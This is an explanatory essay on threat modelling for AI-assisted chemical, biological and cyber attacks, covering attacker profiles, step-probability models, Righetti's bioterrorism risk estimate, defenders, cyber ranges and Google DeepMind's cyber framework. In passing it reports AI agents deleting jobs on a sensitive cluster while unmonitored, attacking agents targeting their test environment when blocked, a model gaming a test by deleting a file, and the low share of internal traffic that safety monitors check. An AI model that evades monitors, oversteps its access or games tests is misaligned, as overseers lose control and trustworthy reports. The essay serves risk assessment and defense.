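One argument for planning around novices is that there are many of them. Far more people have a science degree than have run a virology laboratory, so even a tiny chance of success per person can add up. A novice also owes more of any success to the AI model, whereas a state can hire the experts it needs. Safeguards against novices are also comparatively easy to build, because unsophisticated attackers are more likely to say what they want.

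Few people want to commit mass murder, and past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare, with limited casualties. Anthropic argues that a small increase in the chance of a pandemic still matters because a pandemic would be so destructive. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons that spread from person to person, but weaker for chemical weapons, because Anthropic expects that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale and might be caught along the way.

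Capable actors need less help from the model and can do more with it. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked. That took specialists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the same tools would have been little use to a novice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argues that such actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

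The main objection to assuming state attackers is that a state with its own institutes may not need any particular company's model and can often use another. Guarding against states also restricts other users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. An attack with a novel weapon would also require a well-funded team to break international law, succeed in making the weapon and then release it, a sequence Anthropic thinks is highly unlikely.

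Novice and expert profiles can't replace each other, but evaluators can run each trial where its result would change a decision. A novice trial can determine whether a small, cheap model needs strict safeguards, and Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models behind the frontier. It treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, so another novice trial of those would change very little. The money would be better spent on the expert profile, where the chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1 came from three people, one of whom gave the model a zero.

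## Which steps hold an attacker back?

Filling one gap in an attacker's abilities can matter far more than filling another. Suppose a harm pathway has n steps and the attacker has to get through all of them. If the chance of getting through the first step is p1, the second p2 and so on, and the steps are independent, the chance P of completing the whole pathway is:

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Help with one step multiplies P by that step's new probability divided by its old one. The table shows a hypothetical pathway with five steps.

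| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Step 1 perfected | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| Step 3 raised to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Step 3 raised to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Steps 3 and 5 raised to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 41% |

Making the first step certain to succeed barely changes the attack's chance of success, because attackers already complete that step nine times out of ten. Raising the third step's probability of success to 0.5 makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

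A probability can't rise above 1, so help with a step can multiply P by at most 1/p. That limit is 20 for the third step and about 1.1 for the first. So 1/p measures how much of a bottleneck a step is for a given kind of actor. There is no natural cut-off for calling a step a bottleneck, but one that 19 in 20 people fail clearly qualifies, and one that 1 in 10 fail does not.

The bottleneck can also change. Once the third step reaches 0.9, more help with it adds little, and the fifth step, at 0.6, becomes the main barrier. Evaluators who kept testing models on the third step would be measuring help that no longer makes much difference to the attacker.

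The formula leaves out repeated attempts. Someone with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so a step that is easy to repeat holds people back less than you would expect from its failure rate. Steps are also seldom fully independent, since someone who completes a hard one is usually more skilled or persistent than most.

### How designers look for the hard steps

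Designers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them from past cases, expert opinion, comparisons with other difficult activities and red-teaming. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research group GovAI, used all four methods, each of which has a serious weakness.

Past cases show what stopped people, but there are few of them. By one count that Righetti cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the anthrax letters of 2001. No terrorist has caused an epidemic. Public records also miss plots that the police stopped early or the plotters gave up. They list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, while some specialists believe that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Many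 of the cases cited as evidence that the laboratory work is hard date from the 1980s and 1990s, before some of the methods became simpler.

AI companies could add cases from their own records, but they have only begun to. In September 2026, Anthropic said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). The five cases Anthropic then published all involved trained scientists, so they are weak evidence about where a novice would get stuck.

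Experts can judge steps that no terrorist has reached, but they disagree widely. Some told Righetti that even someone with a PhD in laboratory biology would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own speciality. Others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. Several based their judgments on how many months their own students had needed, which is a poor guide to an unusually gifted or determined attacker.

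A comparison class is a set of other, better-documented activities. Surgeons, for example, make a serious error in about 3% of operations. If a virus protocol has 14 hard sections and an expert fails each one 3% of the time, the expert completes the whole protocol 65% of the time. For novices, such comparisons gave estimates from almost zero to an upper limit of 85%, depending on whether the comparison was a general table of human error rates or beginners flying gliders. Righetti used these figures only as a rough check, and they are not reliable enough for much more.

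In one red-teaming test, 36 of 38 companies that sell synthetic DNA shipped the testers pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. The industry's consortium replied that many of its members had flagged the order and filled it only because it came from an organisation they trusted. A real attacker would not have that reputation, so the test may have made getting the DNA look easier than it is.

All of these methods assume that somebody has already chosen the right threat scenario. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing for capabilities that decades of debate about risky biological research have marked as dangerous, instead of testing against specific pathogens or threat scenarios. They cite a National Academies panel which concluded that predicting exactly how attackers will misuse biology is futile. Their approach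 lowers the risk of choosing the wrong scenario, but evaluators still need some account of an attacker and a pathway to tell whether lacking these capabilities is holding anyone back.

### One attack in detail

Righetti worked through a single threat model to reach a numerical estimate. In his scenario, one to five people, acting independently of any state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and start an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose contagious viruses because they could kill far more people than the other weapons available to such a group. He chose attackers like these because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to change the outcome.

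The attackers face three barriers. They have to identify a virus that would spread, build it in a laboratory, and obtain materials and operate for months without anyone stopping them. Righetti rates the first two as hard and the third as medium. Many of the experts he interviewed preferred the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which every layer of defence has holes but the layers together stop most attempts, and rejected the idea of one decisive step.

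For each barrier he describes an AI capability that would lower it, and defines the threshold as the result of a study that somebody could run:

| Capability | Result that would show a model has it |
|---|---|
| Lab Coach | In a randomised trial, AI lets 10 percentage points more science graduates complete an influenza protocol within three months |
| Ops Coach | In a randomised trial, graduates with AI have two weeks to write attack plans, and judges give the plans an average of 7 out of 9 |
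| Virus Discovery | Expert red-teamers produce a design that most judges think would cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 |

For comparison, teams of three with only internet access scored 3.5 out of 9 in a 2023 study that used the same scale as the Ops Coach trial.

Thresholds like these are much easier to argue about than "significant uplift", but they are still hard to measure. The laboratory trial has 100 participants, 50 in each group. A rise in success from 1% to 11% would mean five or six successes with AI against one or none without it, so a little bad luck could hide the effect. Righetti therefore asks readers to assume that a second research team replicates the result. The 153-participant trial described earlier gives no sign that mid-2025 models had crossed the Lab Coach threshold.

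### The six-parameter model

Righetti estimates the expected number of deaths per year by multiplying six quantities:

A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who would also get past practical obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police. R is the share who would seriously try in a given year, meaning at least a month of effort. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

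He estimates the first four separately for three groups. An arrow marks a value that changes if AI models become both a Lab Coach and an Ops Coach.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
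| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(His tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.) E stays at 20% and D at 2.5 million deaths.

With today's abilities, about 89,000 people could make such a virus, and the chance of an epidemic from a lone attack is 0.15% a year. With the two AI coaches and no new safeguards, 981,000 people could do it and the chance rises to 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year at the value US agencies place on a life. Adding Virus Discovery raises the annual chance of an epidemic to 1.3%. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because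 the epidemics become deadlier.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for today's annual chance, without AI coaches, is 0.02% to 1.4%, which includes the 1.0% estimate for a world with them. The range with coaches is 0.15% to 13%. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many trained biologists would ever attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, and no test of an AI model can measure either.

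A test can measure less of the increase than the headline figure suggests. If we multiply out the table, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% takes the annual chance from about 0.17% to 0.57%. The other two thirds of the increase come from assumptions that the trial doesn't test. Righetti assumes that AI also doubles the biologists' success rate, raises everyone else's tenfold, and makes people without doctorates twice as likely to try, because an easier attack is more attractive. He acknowledges this and shows how strongly the assumptions interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

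The Ops Coach adds nothing to the result because Righetti leaves O unchanged. AI would help with the practical obstacles, but the people who reach those obstacles with AI's help would be less able than those who reach them today, and he expects these two effects to cancel out.

The model also extrapolates generously from the trial, turning a 10-point gain among participants into a 10-point gain among all 20 million graduates. Participants are paid to keep going for three months, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would last three, and 8% would last a year. Forecasters he surveyed thought that a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve, so most of today's successes would come from the few who persist. For the gain to apply to all graduates, an AI coach would also have to help the majority who would quit early,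 or keep them from quitting. On the other hand, anyone who used it for a year would probably gain more than a three-month trial could show.

### Why the numbers don't multiply exactly

Multiplying the figures in the table doesn't give Righetti's results. The table implies that about 152,000 people could make the virus today, but he reports 89,000. Some of the difference is rounding, because his summary and main text use different inputs. The main text uses 26% instead of 33% for getting past the obstacles, 65% instead of 67% for the biologists, and 0.05% instead of 0.1% for everyone else's laboratory success. Those values give 97,500 people.

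The rest arises because Righetti reports medians from 100,000 simulated runs, each of which draws every input from a range and adds up the three groups. Most of the ranges have a long upper tail, which pulls the average above the median. The clearest case is deaths per epidemic, which he puts at 0.1 million to 10 million. He mostly uses log-normal curves, which have this kind of tail. A log-normal curve over that range has an average of about 2.7 million, close to his 2.5 million, but a median of only 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million therefore gives 3,750 deaths a year, while the median run gives 2,000.

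This matters when weighing the risk against the cost of safeguards, because the expected number of deaths is the mean of all the runs, not the median. A log-normal curve fitted to his baseline range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year has a mean of roughly 9,000, more than four times the figure he reports, so his headline figure understates the danger if his ranges are right.

### What the reviewers thought

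Six subject-matter experts, most of them in biosecurity, and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) reviewed the model in spring 2025. They read a draft and entered their own range for every input, which was meant to take about five hours. Then they saw one another's reasons and could revise their ranges. Their median estimate of the annual chance was 0.1% without the two AI coaches and 0.6% with them, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

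Those medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers disagreed sharply. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The six experts thought that AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought that the cost of DNA and equipment would limit the increase however good AI's advice became. Several argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism, the reverse of the model's assumption.

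The reviewers had also read his estimates before giving theirs, so part of the agreement may be anchoring. A larger survey is better evidence on this point, because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had not seen his figures. Its closest question gave 0.3% a year, rising to about 2%, though those answers probably include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. But all of them worked from the same few cases, so a shared mistake would not show up as disagreement.

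### Knowledge and materials

A harm is knowledge-limited if attackers mostly fail at steps where information, advice or skill would help them, and material-limited if they mostly fail because they lack a scarce physical item. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its February 2026 risk analysis, though it says it is working with the US Department of Energy to model nuclear risks properly.

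The chain formula supports this reasoning, but only as a claim that the absolute risk stays small while materials are scarce. Help with knowledge multiplies P by the same ratio however scarce the materials are. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material for a nuclear bomb and, if it does, a 20% chance of knowing how to use it. Its chance of success is 0.002%. An AI model that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise this to 0.01%, a fivefold increase but a gain of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the group had an even chance of getting the material, the same help would raise its chance of success from 10% to 50%.

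The argument is strongest for a lone attacker and weakest for a state that already has the materials, as in CSIS's enrichment example. It also assumes that knowledge doesn't help anyone get materials, but Righetti's Ops Coach is a model that provides such help. The argument fits radiological weapons less well than nuclear ones, because radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use such material widely. The better reason for giving them less attention is probably that they would kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

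Materials and production can limit biological attacks too. Righetti leaves out a mass attack with anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, partly because it would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained. Advice alone would not give a lone attacker the means to produce that much. Anthropic's exclusion of nuclear weapons is reasonable for the small groups in its analysis, but the company states it in a footnote without giving any figures or explaining what change in the supply of materials would make it reconsider.

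### The case against the numbers

Many specialists doubt that anyone should attach probabilities to events this rare. The National Academies' complaint that risk models treat terrorists as random events also applies here, because R is a fixed rate that doesn't reflect how an attacker chooses among alternatives. Forecasts of very rare events are also almost impossible to check. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in the next five years at 50%, but one outcome could not have shown whether that was right. Researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and an official who reads only the summary may mistake a figure like 0.15% for a measurement.

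Multiplying probabilities across a long chain of steps tends to give an estimate that is too low. People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 1, and they forget that an attacker who has passed the early steps is more likely than average to pass the later ones. One reviewer found that the process seemed to compound errors, and lost track of their own views while working through it.

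Righetti replies that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that a simple model lets critics find the assumption they dispute instead of accepting or rejecting an opaque verdict. Anthropic cites his work as preliminary evidence that AI could make such attacks materially more likely, then describes the risk from its own models as "very low but not negligible". That phrase is also an estimate, but readers can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million, or which fact would change it.

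The reply is convincing about the inputs, but less so about the final estimate. The most useful number in the model may be the ratio between the two scenarios, because some of the worst uncertainties cancel out of it. If a release had a 10% chance of causing an epidemic instead of 20%, both annual probabilities would halve and the increase would still be sevenfold. But the uncertainty about motive doesn't cancel, because AI helps novices more than experts. If trained biologists were ten times as likely to try as Righetti assumes, the top of his range, today's risk would be much higher and the AI coaches would multiply it by less than three. He expects further research to narrow this range less than the others. Government agencies probably have the best chance of narrowing it, because they may know of plots that never became public.

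## What do threat models assume about defenders?

Every probability in a harm pathway depends partly on what defenders do. Righetti's estimate that one in three science graduates would get past the practical obstacles accounts for the police and for suppliers who screen orders. A designer who never mentions defenders still makes an assumption about them, usually that they will keep doing what they do now.

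Most defences lower the chance that an attacker completes some step. A few reduce the damage after every step has succeeded.

| Defence | What it changes in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Chance of getting the materials |
| Policing | Chance of working for months unnoticed |
| Software patching | Chance that a known flaw still lets the attacker in |
| Network monitoring | Chance of finishing before someone responds |
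| The developer's safeguards | Chance of getting the AI model's help |
| Vaccines and treatments | Number of deaths after a release |

A vaccine that halves the deaths also halves the expected harm from every attacker, including one who used another company's model. The developer's safeguards affect only the people who want help from that developer's model. If s is the chance that an attacker gets past them, the attacker's overall chance of success is:

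s × (chance with the model) + (1 − s) × (chance without it)

In the five-step example above, raising the hardest step's probability of success to 0.5 raised the whole pathway's from 1.5% to 15%. If one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards and the rest stay at 1.5%, the average probability of success across attackers is 2.9%.

Estimating s is hard. OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits on those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker may not get ten attempts.

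### Cyber tests and the missing defender

Evaluators who test whether a model can attack a network must build the network and decide whether anyone is monitoring it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. AISI described the two it was using earlier this year as small company networks in which the attacker already had a foothold. They had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model did not need to avoid detection.

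The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The controls hindered the attacker, but nobody responded to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so in a real company much would depend on whether anyone noticed within five hours.

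Other evidence suggests that hiding is still hard for these models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. The success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but the rate for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Evasion matters far more when defenders are monitoring the network.

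*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to the test. One of them removed the malware, tightened the firewall, detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it in 48. In another exercise, the attacker stole the password data for every account after an hour and 44 minutes, then took control of the server that manages logins. One defender wasted its early detection by making familiar human mistakes. It didn't change the passwords, left the monitoring on its default settings and locked itself out. Results from a range with a defender are therefore not very informative unless the evaluators also report how good the defender was. Some attacking agents went after the test environment itself when defenders blocked them, so a more realistic range also needs stronger containment.

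Defenders also have to keep the organisation running. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) ran 134 attacks against automated defenders and human operators, some with simulated employees using the network. The automated defender that best limited the attackers' damage also harmed the organisation most through its own countermeasures. Human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found a similar trade-off in contests where AI agents had 15 minutes to attack and defend. The agents patched 54.3% of flaws, but only 23.9% if the service also had to stay up, and 15.2% if they also had to keep attackers out. Newer models would probably do better on all three measures, but a threat model that uses the 54.3% figure would still assume a defender who can let services go down.

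Companies can also include assumptions about defenders in a capability threshold. OpenAI counts a model's cyber ability as Critical if, for example, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra. Since Astra broke Zero Energy but not Irregular's fully hardened targets, whether it meets the threshold depends largely on what OpenAI means by "hardened".

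### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expect AI to help them harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. AISI tried using AI for hardening by having several frontier models attack a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the live version. Every model found something worth patching. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI after the July break-in to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive model.

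Finding a flaw does not fix it. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, which protect owners only once installed. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) distinguishes flaws in ordinary cloud applications, which may be hard to find but quick to fix, from flaws in industrial equipment and internet-connected appliances, which can be easy to find but nearly impossible to fix because owners rarely update these devices.

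Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a cloud company needs 10 days to fix it, so the attackers are always too late. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company still takes ten, the company is exposed for nine days. If AI also cuts the company's time to one day, the gap closes again. A factory controller that goes two years without an update is exposed for 710 days before AI and 729 days after, so faster attackers hardly change how long it is exposed, but AI does change how many people are able to attack it.

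A threat model has to specify the kind of target it assumes, and it should count only defences that exist. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. The NCSC also plans a national "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that would find flaws and contain breaches. But SecurityWeek describes the project as still inviting partners, so an assessment of next year's risk shouldn't count it.

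### Why biology is harder to defend

Software companies can copy a patch to millions of machines, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to take it. The biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that biological risks favour the attacker because pathogens replicate themselves, and that dangerous abilities are harder to measure in biology than in cyber. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by the research organisation RAND, reports the same advantage for attackers. Only access to resources still favours defenders, and it may not for long.

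This argument mostly concerns what happens once somebody has a working pathogen. Before that, a biological attacker has a harder job than a hacker, who doesn't need a laboratory. The RAND proposals include faster review of vaccines and defences that work against many pathogens, such as disinfecting air and surfaces. These broad defences help anyone writing threat models because they reduce the damage even if the designer guessed the wrong pathogen.

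The overlap between harmful and useful biology also makes it hard for AI developers to filter questions. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists make live vaccines by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's filters therefore block dangerous questions, ambiguous ones, and a margin of questions that are very likely harmless. A narrower filter would inconvenience fewer scientists but let more attackers through.

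Outside the companies, much depends on whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. The US government has a framework for this screening, but CSIS reports that a revised version, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. CSIS wants the update to cover both public and private laboratories. The 1918 influenza test that Righetti cites is some reason not to assume that screening works. Anyone who assumes that screening will stop most novices should say which rules they are relying on and how the estimate would change if suppliers didn't follow them.

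### The filters that were off

When Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons as very low in February 2026, it counted real-time filters among its main protections. At the time, the filters were not running on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August disclosure that about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges without the filters from May 2025 to April 2026. A flag meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker, the less capable of its two weapons profiles.

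Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

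That is fairly reassuring, but an attacker could still have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like red-teaming, and staff only sampled that group. The short length of the conversations isn't much comfort either, because the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges and an attacker could have spread the work over many short conversations.

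Anthropic has since changed its rating of the February risk to low. The gap was only part of the reason for concern, because the company also concluded that other unknown gaps are now more likely. February's report had not treated the feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise. Tests of how well the filters resist jailbreaks could not have found the gap, since nobody had to break the filters to get past them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says that if someone told him they had got around the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the filters rather than broken them.

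When the threat actor is the AI system itself, the defence is the company's own monitoring, which can also fall short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, says the monitors check 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the monitors picked actions independently, an agent that took 100 harmful actions in the other traffic would have an 18% chance of having at least one checked. In one incident, unmonitored agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

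### If the defences hold, and if they fail

An assessment can ask what a model adds while present defences hold, or what it adds if they fail. The answers can differ greatly. In this invented example, an attacker has a 2% chance of completing the technical work alone and a 20% chance with the model. While the developer's safeguards hold, the attacker gets the model's help 5% of the time. Of the attackers who finish the technical work, 10% get past outside defences such as DNA screening and policing while those defences hold, and 60% do if those defences fail.

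| | Success without the model | Success with the model available | Added by the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defences hold | 0.2% | 0.29% | 0.09 |
| Outside defences fail | 1.2% | 1.74% | 0.54 |
| Developer's safeguards fail | 0.2% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Both fail | 1.2% | 12% | 10.8 |

Losing the outside defences makes the model's contribution 6 times as large, losing the safeguards makes it 20 times as large, and losing both makes it 120 times as large, because the effects multiply. Even an unlikely failure can matter. If the outside defences hold and there is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail, the expected contribution is 0.26 points, and about two thirds of it comes from the case in which the safeguards fail.

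Zero Energy belongs near the bottom row, because the models ran without safeguards and nobody was watching the network. It is good evidence of what a model could do for someone who stole its files, or in a company with poor monitoring. As Thesis9 points out, it does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Anthropic says its security is not designed to stop states or sophisticated insiders from stealing its models, so the safeguards-fail rows apply to those attackers.

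The February report used one rating scale for both questions. Anthropic based its rating for known weapons largely on its filters. It based its "low" rating for novel weapons on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers, and the only protection it listed was continued monitoring of the model's abilities. The gap in the filters therefore undermined the first rating but had little effect on the second. Anthropic no longer makes that judgement about its strongest models, so the rating for novel weapons increasingly depends on safeguards too.

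## How is a harm pathway turned into tests?

After designers describe the attacker, the hard steps and the defences, they still need a task they can run and score. Designing that task takes about eight decisions. Suppose a gang of three wants to trick companies into paying false invoices. The gang has a few thousand dollars and plenty of time, but no inside knowledge of any company.

1. List the steps. The gang has to pick a company, learn who approves its payments and which suppliers it pays, send a convincing invoice, and move the money before anyone notices.
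2. Mark the bottlenecks. Learning who pays whom takes days for each company, and banks block most of the transfers. Writing the invoice is easy.
3. Name the sub-capability that each bottleneck needs. For the research, it is piecing together a company's payment habits from scattered public pages. Moving the money depends on accounts and accomplices, which a model can't supply, so the designers record that step but don't test it.
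4. Decide what would count as evidence. The model should name the right employee and the right supplier, and point to the pages that show it. A fluent essay on invoice fraud is not evidence.
5. Design a safe proxy task. The designers invent 20 companies with a few hundred web pages each, including outdated staff lists and people with similar names. The research stays hard, and no real company is exposed.
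6. Set a human baseline. Five fraud investigators do the same task with a search engine and get 12 companies right on average, at three hours each. This shows how hard the task is. To measure uplift, the designers would also need people as inexperienced as the gang.
7. Fix the scoring. A company counts only if both names are right, and the model gets three attempts.
8. Write down what each result would mean. A score below 4 rules out useful help. A score from 4 to 12 leads to a trial with volunteers playing the gang. Above 12, the designers stop counting research as a barrier and ask whether the banks' checks still hold.

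Besides bottlenecks, Gekker and colleagues include abilities worth testing because they let an attacker work at a much larger scale. The gang could research one company in three days without help, but a model that did it in a minute would let them try thousands.

They also advise designers to list every kind of output that would pass the test and check that none is easier to produce than the intended solution. The model that scored well by deleting a file found a solution missing from such a list. For the eighth decision, the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have to weigh both the danger of cyber abilities and how much the same abilities help defenders.

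### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., March 2025) applies most of this procedure to hacking. The researchers began with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. Many were mundane, such as researching published flaws, fixing scripts or polishing fraudulent emails. The researchers used these records, along with files on past breaches, to choose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit unpublished flaws. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

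Starting from observed cases keeps designers from planning around exotic attackers. But the records cover only attackers Google noticed, who were using the models of the time, so they can't include attacks that only later models make possible.

The team then divided attacks into the seven phases of the "cyberattack chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists studied 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment and the WannaCry ransomware, with at least two specialists on each. They estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take a median security expert at Google without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

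| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious code | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Makes sure it stays there | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs it from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
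| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

A single attack can change such averages greatly. In the last row, actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

A bottleneck here is an expensive phase, whereas in the earlier five-step example it was a step that most attackers fail. The two definitions can give very different results. If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same money would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Removing a step that 19 in 20 attackers fail could multiply successes by up to 20. Measuring cost suits the attacker Google's specialists had in mind, a professional who can complete every phase given enough days. It doesn't suit a novice, who may never manage to write the malicious code however long they try.

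The 10% line is also low. If all seven phases cost the same, each would take 14% and every one would be a bottleneck.

To test the bottlenecks, the team took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, the company where Gekker and colleagues work. Because the challenges were private, their solutions were unlikely to be in a model's training data. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a small isolated system and succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text. Some required the model to exploit a flaw, others to avoid security software or to work through a simulated network. The model could run 30 commands per challenge.

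The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both warm-up challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden and 30% at developing malware, but only 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting flaws. From this and a review of other tests, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected other parts of the chain, especially evading detection, disguising code and keeping access to a system after breaking in. This may be the paper's most useful finding, because defenders who rely on published tests would get little warning about those phases. The 40% figure is less solid, since the team suggested that the hiding tasks were easier partly because they needed fewer long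 sequences of perfectly typed commands.

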